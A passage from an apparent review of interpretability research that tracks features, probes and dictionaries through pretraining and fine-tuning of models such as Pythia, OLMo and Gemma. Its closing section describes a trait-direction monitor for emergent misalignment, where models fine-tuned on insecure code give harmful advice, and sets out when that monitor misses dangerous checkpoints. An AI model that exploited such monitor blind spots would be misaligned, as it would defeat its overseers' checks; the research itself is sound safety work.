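An error in any one matching rule is unlikely to explain this agreement. The accuracy jump in Pythia doesn't depend on a dictionary, and neither does the evidence in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026). That paper measures how many dimensions the hidden states occupy around each token. In Pythia, this number became linked to linguistic properties of the text relatively early in training, and the links persisted. Apertus, another open model, already had these links at its earliest available checkpoint, but it had trained on 210 billion tokens by then. The paper therefore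 doesn't claim that the two models share a turning point, and step 1,000 may be particular to Pythia.

The studies also differ in how precisely they can date early changes. Ge and colleagues have 11 checkpoints before step 1,000, so they can tell that most features were not yet forming at step 500. Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000, so they can't tell whether a carrier formed at step 50 or step 950.

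Large changes can also happen well after an early turning point. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M that Stecher and colleagues studied fell from 612 to 39, while the model's overall loss kept improving smoothly. The layer's hidden states had collapsed into far fewer dimensions, and training the SAE on ten times as much data didn't bring the features back. At the end of pretraining, replacing the hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. The layer did change, but because the SAE reconstructed it so poorly, the drop in active dictionary features doesn't measure how many features the model lost.

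### Why the studies disagree about how long features last

In the crosscoders, most emergent features persist. With separate SAEs, about 50 of the 2,408 features active at the end of training in Pythia-160M stand out as long-lived. The models come from the same family, and in one case are the same size, so the difference in methods probably explains most of this gap.

Separately trained SAEs can miss a feature that the model still has. In the repeated runs described earlier, two SAEs for the same layer of the same Pythia model shared 42% of their features. A carrier needs three successful matches in a row. If each match had an independent 42% chance, only 7% of the features in a model that never changed would qualify. The matches aren't independent, since some features turn up in nearly every run, but the calculation illustrates how requiring consecutive matches can exclude features that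 haven't changed. The SAEs here also had little training. Their settings imply at most 256,000 tokens each, about a thousandth of what Xu and colleagues used for their first SAE. Stecher and colleagues report that the number of carriers varied by no more than 12% between seeds, but different seeds could produce similar numbers of carriers with different features. Matching two SAEs at a single checkpoint would show how many of the deaths are artefacts.

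Crosscoders err in the other direction, toward finding too much persistence. Using one dictionary entry for many checkpoints leaves room for other features, so training favours shared entries wherever one firing pattern fits tolerably well. Ge and colleagues also gave every checkpoint's decoder the same starting weights. SAE-Track has even stronger built-in continuity, because a feature's index never ends and can only change its meaning.

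Tracking methods can classify the same gradual change differently. Suppose the feature for "firm" responds equally to every use of the word at first, but gradually narrows to companies, which make up half of the uses. As in the earlier example of French and Spanish, SAE-Track would show one changed entry, while a crosscoder would tend to show two features. For a rare word, the old and new firing patterns have a correlation of about 0.71, so Stecher and colleagues' rule would count them as a single surviving feature. If the feature kept narrowing until it had lost about three quarters of its original tokens, the rule would instead count a death and a birth.

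A chain of such matches can also drift. Suppose a feature responds to "red" and "blue" at one checkpoint, "blue" and "green" at the next, and "green" and "yellow" at the one after that. If all four words are rare and equally frequent, each pattern has a correlation of about 0.5 with the next, but the first and last have nothing in common. This is mostly not a concern for the carriers, because the researchers also compared the patterns at step 1,000 directly with the final ones and found high correlations. A study that reports only the matches between neighbouring checkpoints would need the same direct comparison.

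Xu, Ge and Stecher and their colleagues all find that a feature's direction keeps changing after the feature has become recognisable. Stecher and colleagues find almost no similarity between directions at step 1,000 and at the end of training, while Ge and colleagues still find some between directions just after that step and at the end. Stecher and colleagues' comparison starts in the middle of the turning point, which may be enough to explain the difference.

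### Features in the untrained model

All of these methods that include step 0, before any training, find features there. Xu and colleagues see entries for single tokens, Ge and colleagues see features that later fade, and about a third of Stecher and colleagues' carriers are already weakly active. The experiments with random networks showed that such features needn't reflect any learning.

The number of features is a poor guide to learning. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues' SAEs had 3,327 active features at step 0, 3,198 at step 1,000 and 2,408 at the end of training. Over the same period, the features themselves and the relationships between them changed. Only 2% of the active features at step 0 belonged to the hierarchy beneath the eventual carriers, compared with 31% at step 1,000 and 64% at the end.

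In the same data, a feature counts as active only if it responds to at least 0.5% of tokens, or 100 of the 20,000 in the sample. This threshold probably excludes many of the features that people would most like to follow, such as one for a particular country or a type of security flaw.

### Models, checkpoints and cost

The largest model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 1.5 billion, partly because few developers release the training checkpoints such studies need. Xu and colleagues list 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model and well over a thousand for OLMo, but none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3.

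The other reason is that a crosscoder needs a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, so its size grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest one for Pythia-160M, with 98,304 features and 32 checkpoints, has about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model itself. Bayazit and colleagues limited the computation by comparing only two or three checkpoints, which took about 6 and 12 hours respectively on a single graphics processor. They expect difficulties with models over 7 billion parameters, though computing each checkpoint's part separately might help.

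*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared a joint dictionary with several alternatives on Pythia-160M's readout matrix, rather than on its hidden states. An SAE trained only on the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints described each of them well, but used far more active entries and had no common index across checkpoints. The joint dictionary kept both the sparse code and the common index, but needed extra parameters at every checkpoint. Warm starts avoid most of that overhead, but entries can still change meaning.

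## Probes and model outputs followed through pretraining

Dictionaries can show roughly when features form, but people often want to know when a model learned something more specific, such as that "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". Researchers can fit a probe at each checkpoint and find when it can first predict from the hidden states whether the subject is singular or plural. They can also find when the model first gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The probe usually succeeds at an earlier checkpoint.

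Probing a model during pretraining goes back at least to *Probing Across Time* (2021), which applied various probes to checkpoints of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, to find when it acquired different kinds of knowledge. In 2023, researchers compared an internal measure with a model's behaviour and changed the training to test whether one depended on the other.

### Syntactic attention and grammar

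In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, another model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. To measure this, the researchers used the heads' attention to guess which word each word depends on, and counted the correct guesses. They measured the model's grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should score the acceptable sentence higher.

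They dated a sudden change in a measure f by finding the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If three successive readings are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40, the value at the middle one is the later increase minus the earlier one, or 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. With all three seeds, syntactic attention jumped at the start of a steep drop in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. BLiMP accuracy began to rise quickly slightly later, during the same drop.

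This order doesn't show that grammar depends on the attention pattern. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
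| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout pretraining lowered BLiMP accuracy to 0.67 and removed its sudden rise. General damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain this, since rewarding the pattern raised the loss even more without lowering BLiMP accuracy. Saphra, a co-author, had raised the possibility in her essay that syntactic attention is vestigial, and this result is good evidence that it isn't. But 0.67 is still well above chance, so the model found other ways to handle some of the grammar. Among ordinary models with different seeds, stronger syntactic attention wasn't associated with better grammar.

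BLiMP accuracy also depends on the readout, so some of the delay between the appearance of the attention pattern and the improvement in grammatical accuracy could be the time the readout needed to adjust.

### Splitting a change in a score

*Learning to Read Out*, the study of Pythia's readout from the end of the last section, addresses this possibility directly. A token's score is h·w, where h is the last hidden state and w is the token's readout weights. Between two checkpoints it changes by

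Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together.

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one. The model chooses "are" over "is" when the dot product of the hidden state with the difference in their readout weights ("are" minus "is") is positive. Early in training this difference is (−2, 0), perhaps because "is" is more common. The dot product is then −2 for both subjects, so the model always chooses "is" and is right half the time. A probe with w = (0, 1) gives 1 for the plural subject and −1 for the singular one, so it identifies the subject's number correctly in both cases.

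Later, the hidden states are (1, 3) after a plural subject and (1, −3) after a singular one, and the readout difference is (−2, 1). The margins are now 1 and −5, so the model gets both right. The plural margin has risen by 3, with 0 from the hidden-state term, 1 from the readout term and 2 from the product. The model needed both changes to get the plural right, because the margin would still be −2 with only the new hidden state and −1 with only the new readout.

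A readout swap measures the middle term by applying one checkpoint's readout to another checkpoint's hidden states. The researchers compared swaps, probes refitted at each checkpoint, and the model's own choice between two tokens. Chance is 0.50 for the model's choice:

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement, Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
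| Agreement across varied phrases, Pythia-6.9B | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| "The author that admires the senators…", Pythia-1B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| "Himself" or "herself", Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The probe was clearly ahead of the model on agreement at step 512, while the two rose together on "himself" and "herself". In the first two rows, the model had improved by step 1,000, but the exact length of the delay is unknown because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

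At step 512, no readout from another intermediate checkpoint raised agreement above chance. As in the small example, a more mature readout wasn't enough, because the hidden states also had to change. A slow readout therefore can't fully explain the delay in agreement.

Swaps did help at step 1,000, where using Pythia-1B's final readout raised accuracy on simple agreement from 0.800 to 0.925. But accuracy fell to 0.566 when the researchers first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. They fitted this rotation to the whole vocabulary, so it may have misaligned the few directions that matter for agreement.

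Replacing the step-256 readout with the step-1,000 readout lowered next-token loss on step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats, averaged over text in nine languages. Only 2.3% of that text was English, which makes up nearly all of Pythia's training data. On the English text, the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best readout lowered it by only 0.05 nats. The large average lag therefore mostly reflects languages that are rare in Pythia's training data.

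### When the readout develops

To see when the readout itself changes, the researchers fitted crosscoders, the joint dictionaries described in the last section, to the readout's weights, which requires no text. They combined six measures of change, including how much the decoder vectors turn and change in length, into a score that is high only when several of the measures change at once.

In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. These peaks were higher than would normally occur if the six measures lined up by chance. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked 1–3% of the way through the main training stage, but the peak didn't clearly exceed chance. In Pythia, measures of the raw weights, which don't depend on a dictionary, showed the largest movement just before this window.

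Around the same time, the readout began to group words by meaning. The researchers tested 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from the English word database WordNet. In Pythia-160M, probes could identify all 35 from the readout weights by step 1,000.

How individual dictionary features change during training is less certain. In Pythia-1B, 24% of them peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% without the checkpoints before step 256.

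A few features accounted for most of the agreement margin. The researchers rebuilt Pythia-1B's final readout from the dictionary, applied it to hidden states from step 1,000, and got an accuracy of 0.900. Removing eight features lowered this to 0.487, while keeping only those eight gave 0.938. Removing the same eight directions from the hidden states lowered the accuracy of the model's own step-1,000 readout from 0.781 to 0.500, so the model was already using some of these directions at that step.

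In a final experiment, the researchers trained three 31-million-parameter models on the same data from the same starting weights, varying only the readout's learning rate. The typical dictionary feature reached its greatest length at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The early gap between a probe and the model's output was also largest in the model with the slowest readout. At step 128, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats below that of the normal model, but by the end of training all three losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

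This is the best evidence that when a behaviour appears can depend on how fast the readout learns. It comes from one run per setting, in models where the readout holds about 42% of the parameters, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B. The probe also predicted only how common the next token would be, so the experiment doesn't show that a faster readout would make agreement appear earlier.

### What a probe can read before training

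The training step at which a probe first detects a feature means little without the probe's accuracy at step 0. When Pythia-6.9B was tested on which of two numbers was greater, a probe on the final checkpoint was right every time, while the model's own answers were right only 63% of the time. But a probe on the untrained model was already 86% accurate, probably because it learned a value for each number's token. The gap between the final probe's accuracy and the model's therefore doesn't show that the trained model had computed the comparison.

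*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in OLMo 3 32B. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its hidden states at one of them, and asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was correct 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The same probe reached 37.2% before any training, because even random attention weights carry traces of the change to later tokens.

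The result also depends on the layer where the vector is added. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time, so an estimate of when this ability appears in training would apply only to one version of the test.

Probes and models may also be scored differently. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, and found that probes could predict the right output tokens before the models could do the task. In one model with 85 million parameters, the probe scored 0.96 on copying five tokens when the model scored 0.26. But the model's score counted only fully correct answers, while the probe's counted each correct token. If errors were independent, 96% accuracy per token would give about 82% on whole answers, so the difference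 in scoring explains part of this gap, but not most of it.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A gap between probe results and model outputs can remain long after the early steps of pretraining. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives Pythia models a list of six entities, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity. The model is correct if it scores the right task highest among 25 candidates. Picking one of the six listed tasks at random would be right 16.7% of the time.

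In a separate implementation of the test, the researchers followed Pythia-1.4B through all its public checkpoints. Probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model's accuracy reached 61.0%. At the end of training, the probe was right on 95.3% of the trials the model got wrong. The researchers found no clear difference in when the two accuracies began to rise, but they couldn't tell when the probe's rise began because it was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint.

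It is tempting to conclude that the readout discards what the probe finds. The paper gives a simple counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and let the hidden state R and the two token scores S be

R = Z and S = (0, Z − 2)

The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always chooses the first answer and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R gives the correct answer in all those cases. But the second score also determines Z exactly, so the output scores have lost no information about Z.

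The agreement results are ambiguous in the same way, because accuracy records only which verb scored higher. In the earlier example, the margin was −2 after both singular and plural subjects, so it contained no information about number. If it had been −1 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones, the model would still have been right only half the time, but its scores would have varied with the subject's number. Comparing the margins for plural and singular subjects would distinguish the two cases.

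To test whether Pythia-1.4B loses information between its final hidden state and its output scores, the researchers trained one classifier on the hidden state and another on the scores of the 25 possible answers, then tested both on differently worded prompts. On the final model's errors, the two classifiers had almost the same log loss (difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), so the test found no sign of lost information.

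This test was weak, however. Each classifier had only 20 training examples per answer, and on these errors they were right just 14.0% and 18.1% of the time. At step 1,000, the classifier trained on the scores had a much lower log loss than the one trained on the hidden state. The model computes the scores from the hidden state, so the scores can't contain more information about the answer, and the difference must come from how well the classifiers learned.

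The researchers also used the probe to correct the model. They shifted the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two disagreed, by half the state's length, and then ran the remaining layers. In Pythia-1.4B, this repaired 1.9% of failures early in pretraining and 66.8% late. In Pythia-6.9B, the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%. A shift of the same size in a wrong direction repaired 7.7% in the final 1.4B model.

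These figures count only the trials the model had got wrong. Over all trials, the same method lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 and raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

The rise in repairs could mean that the probe had improved or that the model responded better to the push. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared pushes towards the probe's answer with pushes towards the correct one:

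| Pythia-1.4B checkpoint | Failures repaired with the correct answer | Failures repaired with the probe's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 9 of 324 | 3 of 324 |
| Step 8,000 | 239 of 298 | 56 of 298 |
| Step 143,000 | 241 of 271 | 174 of 271 |

By step 8,000, the model already responded well when the researchers supplied the correct answer, so most of the later improvement probably comes from the probe being correct more often. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the saved data don't show whether the probe was correct on each trial. In Pythia-6.9B, repairs with the correct answer also kept rising after step 8,000, from 98 of 214 to 159 of 182, so the model's improved response may also have contributed there. None of these repairs shows that the model normally uses the direction the researchers pushed along.

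### Using an old probe on later checkpoints

A probe that stayed accurate as training continued would save developers from testing every checkpoint in full. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a prompt whether OLMo3-7B would answer correctly, then applied each probe unchanged to later checkpoints. This took about 3 minutes per checkpoint instead of 47 because the model didn't have to generate any answers.

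One design, the submodel probe, is a small transformer that receives the model's hidden states from many layers. Another uses LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's existing weight matrices. The table gives average AUROCs over six benchmarks for probes trained at step 200,000:

| Probe | Step 200,000 | Step 800,000 | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel | 0.764 | 0.763 | 0.751 |
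| LoRA | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.568 |

Liu and colleagues explain that the LoRA additions fit one set of weights and become outdated as those weights change. The submodel reads hidden states, which they think change more smoothly. A submodel probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored 0.778 on the last checkpoint, so using the much older probe lowered the score only slightly. The results for Apertus-8B were similar.

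Reading hidden states can't be the full explanation, because a frozen linear probe also reads them and drift can break it, as the theory section showed. The submodel probe may partly learn which questions are hard, and hard questions probably stay hard throughout training. It receives the prompt's token vectors as well as the deeper hidden states, so it could predict difficulty from the text alone. Comparing it with a classifier given only the prompt would help test this.

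A test with damaged models fits this explanation. Adding random noise to the weights lowered the model's average score from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe predicted a drop only from 0.516 to 0.456. The probe's AUROC barely changed, because a probe can rank questions well and still misjudge the model's average score. Developers could still use the probe to detect serious damage, but its predictions would make the damage look much smaller than it was.

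These probes also can't assess a later checkpoint until training has reached it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict an ability before it appeared. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so Howe recorded when the previous-token heads formed. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed, this timing predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

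Howe then designed an artificial language in which previous-token heads were useful for something other than induction, and trained ten models that couldn't learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying in the model's output. An internal precursor is therefore a reliable warning only if it has no other use in the model.

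Some apparent precursors of an ability appear early in training for every task. Billa measured how many dimensions Pythia-2.8B's hidden states occupied on logical deduction problems. The number fell sharply by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, roughly 49,000 steps before the model began to solve the problems. But the same early fall happened for all the other tasks, so it would precede any ability the model learned late.

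### What refitting at every checkpoint hides

Most of the probes in these pretraining studies were refitted at each checkpoint. A rise in score from step 0 shows that the property has become easier to decode linearly. It doesn't show whether the direction representing the property has changed, because each probe is fitted to its own checkpoint's activations.

Researchers can look for such movement by comparing the directions of successive probes, but a frozen probe can still work after the direction changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with versions trained further. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the probes trained on the base models changed by at most 0.053. A 35-degree turn leaves about 82% of the original separation along the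 old direction, which can be enough to classify most prompts correctly.

Testing each probe on every other checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues did for later checkpoints, gives more information than refitting alone. A probe's scores on its own checkpoint show when the property is available, and its scores on other checkpoints show how long the same rule works. If an old probe fails, an affine map like Dingeto's can help show whether the property has only moved with the rest of the space. If the old probe still fails after the map but a refitted one succeeds, the new probe may be relying on a different cue.

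## Comparisons before and after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model by training it further, for example on conversations, coding tasks or images. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining, so researchers expect smaller changes. They can also use the base model as a reference, and they usually want to know only which features fine-tuning added.

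When few features are new, even a fairly accurate method can produce mostly false positives. If 300 of a dictionary's 30,000 features are new, and a method finds all 300 but also wrongly labels 2% of the others as new, then 594 of the 894 features it labels as new are false positives.

### How a crosscoder can make an old feature look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The usual sparsity penalty can shrink a feature's base-model decoder direction to nearly zero length even when both models have the feature. Earlier work had taken a direction that short as a sign that chat training had created the feature.

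This can happen when the feature is weaker in the base model. Suppose its strength is 3 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If s is the true strength and u the reconstructed one, training minimises, for each model,

(s − u)² + λu

The minimum is at u = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the reconstructed strength is 2.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. A feature that grew tenfold therefore looks new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

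The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when the feature is identical in both models. Suppose both represent French along (1, 0), with strength 3 at "maison". One shared entry has a penalty of λ × 3 × (1 + 1) = 6λ. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry, each with strength 3 and one direction of length 1, together have a penalty of 3λ + 3λ = 6λ. The reconstructions are also the same, so using the shared entry doesn't lower the loss.

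Splitting the feature can even take fewer dictionary entries. Suppose it responds to French in both models, to Spanish only in the chat model, and to Italian only in the base model. A clear description needs three entries: a shared one for French, a chat-only one for Spanish, and a base-only one for Italian. But a chat-only entry for French and Spanish and a base-only entry for French and Italian give the same loss with two.

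To detect these errors, the researchers measure how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's hidden states. They multiply the feature's contribution by whatever number β fits those states best:

β = Σ f(d·h) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

Here f is the feature's activation at a token, d is its chat direction, h is the hidden state, and the sums run over tokens. They compute β for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. In the example with two entries, if French and Spanish tokens are equally common, β is 1 for the chat model and 0.5 for the base model. The ratio of 0.5 shows that half of the "chat-only" feature was already in the base model. A new feature should have a ratio close to 0, and a fully shared one should have a ratio close to 1.

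They then repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. If the feature explains the base model's error, shrinkage has probably removed it from the reconstruction. If it explains the base reconstruction, other entries already represent it. Most of the 3,176 features that the ordinary crosscoder labelled as chat-only failed these tests.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, with a fixed average number per token. Because it doesn't penalise the length of decoder directions, it doesn't directly push a weak base direction towards zero. It also discourages splitting French into two entries, since that would use two of the limited places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the tests. The researchers saw similar results in Llama 3 chat models and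 in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

BatchTopK is itself biased towards shared features. A feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favors it over a new feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. This may help explain why Delisle and Tan found no features exclusive to one Pythia checkpoint when they used crosscoders with a fixed number of active entries. When Minder and colleagues selected the entries separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more features that passed both tests.

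### Which chat features survive

Many of the surviving features make sense for an assistant. One is active when the user states something false, and others respond to requests for a summary, a rewrite or an answer of a certain length. A feature for questions about personal experience reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Several features relate to refusal, each with its own triggers. One responded to a hostile remark about French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb.

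About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. In one experiment, the researchers fed the base model's hidden states into the later layers of the chat model, but used the chat model's own states at template tokens. This brought the output about as close to normal as instead adding the most chat-specific half of the features at all tokens.

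Adding features in this way also tests whether they matter. Minder and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the output differed from the chat model's normal output. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder length reduced the divergence by 50%, and adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the ordinary crosscoder, the features with the highest relative decoder length did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse.

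Even adding all the dictionary's features reduced the difference by only 78% over those early tokens and 59% over full responses. On full responses, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct had slightly more effect than the part it reconstructed. An accurate list of new dictionary features can therefore still leave out much of what chat training changed.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a feature is new, either. As the theory section explained, a crosscoder can also create a separate entry when an old feature starts to respond to new tokens, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't distinguish this from a new feature. Researchers could start by checking whether a chat-only feature has nearly the same direction as a shared one.

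### A base-model dictionary as a fixed ruler

A crosscoder needs hidden states from both models during its training. Fitting an SAE to the base model once and reusing it unchanged after every update is simpler, but the SAE can only represent features the base model had. Suppose the hidden state now has three numbers, and the SAE represents French as (1, 0, 0) and an unrelated feature as (0, 1, 0). At "maison" the state is (3, 1, 0), and then fine-tuning adds a feature with strength 5.

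If the new feature lies along (0, 0, 1), the state becomes (3, 1, 5). The SAE's activations are still 3 and 1, so the change appears only in its reconstruction error. If the new feature lies along (0.6, 0, 0.8), the state becomes (6, 1, 4), and the French feature's activation appears to have doubled. Anyone who uses a frozen SAE should therefore report its reconstruction error along with its features.

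Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, used a fixed ruler to prevent forgetting. They trained Gemma 2 9B on eight tasks in a row, from judging stances in Chinese to simplifying German text, and followed its hidden states with frozen SAEs at three layers. Their measure of drift for each feature is

drift = average over tokens of |activation now − reference activation|

The absolute value stops opposite changes from cancelling, so a rise of 2 on one token and a fall of 2 on another give a drift of 2. The training loss penalises a protected feature only when its drift exceeds a budget. With a budget of 0.2, a drift of 0.5 adds (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 and a drift of 0.1 adds nothing. A second term penalises features that the new task uses if they change too little.

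One version of the method stores no old data and protects the features that a new task doesn't use while the model learns that task. Another version stores hidden states from 200 sequences of each earlier task and keeps all the SAE's readings of those states close to their old values. The final average score was 0.379 without protection, 0.539 with the first version and 0.559 with the second. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that protects individual weights, scored 0.524, which is within the normal variation of the first version.

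These results suggest that the SAE's readings track something the tasks depend on. But the version with stored data provides little evidence about individual features. Each SAE has 16,384 entries, while the hidden state has 3,584 numbers, so keeping every reading nearly constant also keeps the hidden state nearly constant, whatever the entries mean. The version without stored data depends more on the SAE separating tasks. In a separate test, a classifier predicted which of two tasks used a feature from its decoder direction (AUROC 0.87–0.88), but performed at chance for single neurons.

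Public SAEs reconstructed only about 57% of the variance in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the researchers' data, so the researchers trained their own, which reached about 90%.

### When the ruler goes out of date

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each time on text that the previous generation had written. A control model received the same amount of training on real text. The researchers applied two versions of the original SAE to every generation, one frozen and one fine-tuned on the new hidden states.

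In a simplified linear setting, they define the cost of keeping an old dictionary as

staleness = error of the old dictionary − error of the best dictionary for the new states

Suppose the dictionary can keep only one direction, and the hidden states have a variance of 9 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1). Keeping (1, 0) leaves an error of 1. If the space rotates by 90 degrees, the old dictionary's error rises to 9, while a new one would still have an error of 1, so the staleness is 9 − 1 = 8. If the variances instead grow to 10 and 2, both dictionaries have an error of 2 and the staleness is zero. Rising error alone therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is out of date.

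In Pythia, the frozen SAE reconstructed the self-trained model's activations increasingly poorly compared with the control's, for every dictionary size and type the researchers tried. In Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Subtracting the control isolates the effect of synthetic text but hides any drift the two models share, so a gap of zero would mean only that the SAE fitted both models equally well. Pythia's control did change during training. Its perplexity on held-out text rose from 23.2 to about 30, which means its predictions got worse.

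Fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the gap in reconstruction. In Pythia, however, probes that used only one, two or five dictionary features still did worse than in the control, while probes on the whole dictionary did about as well as in the control. The information was still there but had spread over more features. This can happen because rotating the dictionary's directions within the same plane does not change the reconstruction. A 45-degree rotation, for example, splits the information one feature carried evenly between two.

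Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind, and ablating features gave mixed results in both models. The researchers trained each series of models only once, so their error bars cover differences between SAEs but not between training runs. Still, the Pythia result shows that good reconstruction after an update doesn't guarantee that each feature has kept its meaning.

### Fixed directions and emergent misalignment

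Researchers can also measure changes along a few directions chosen for a specific purpose. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses seven directions to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave harmfully elsewhere. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving dangerous advice in ordinary conversations.

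The seven directions represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers averaged the original model's hidden states under instructions to show the trait, subtracted the average under opposite instructions, and scaled the result to length 1. At every later checkpoint they averaged the hidden states over 115 neutral prompts and computed

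drift along a trait = (average state now − original average state) · trait direction

For each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they then fitted a predictor that estimated the share of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. An estimate above 6% triggered an alarm. The table gives results for 468 checkpoints from training on new datasets, 217 of which were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned.

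| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of drift among the traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features of a base-model SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The SAE had only 256 entries, so this is a weak test of dictionaries in general. But the choice of directions clearly mattered. The same kind of monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for traits such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

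Training on harmless data can also make a model drift far. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous and on safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Llama drifted 72% as far with the safe answers as with the dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

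The monitor rarely gave early warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it raised an alarm before the model's answers crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. It is mainly useful as a low-compute check for deciding when to run a full behavioural test.

The monitor also depended on the training method it had been fitted to. The runs above trained only small LoRA additions to the weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, drift levelled off within 10 steps rather than about 60, and the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start. One likely reason is that it measures distance from the starting point, so a model that starts misaligned and stays that way shows little drift.

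### Frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

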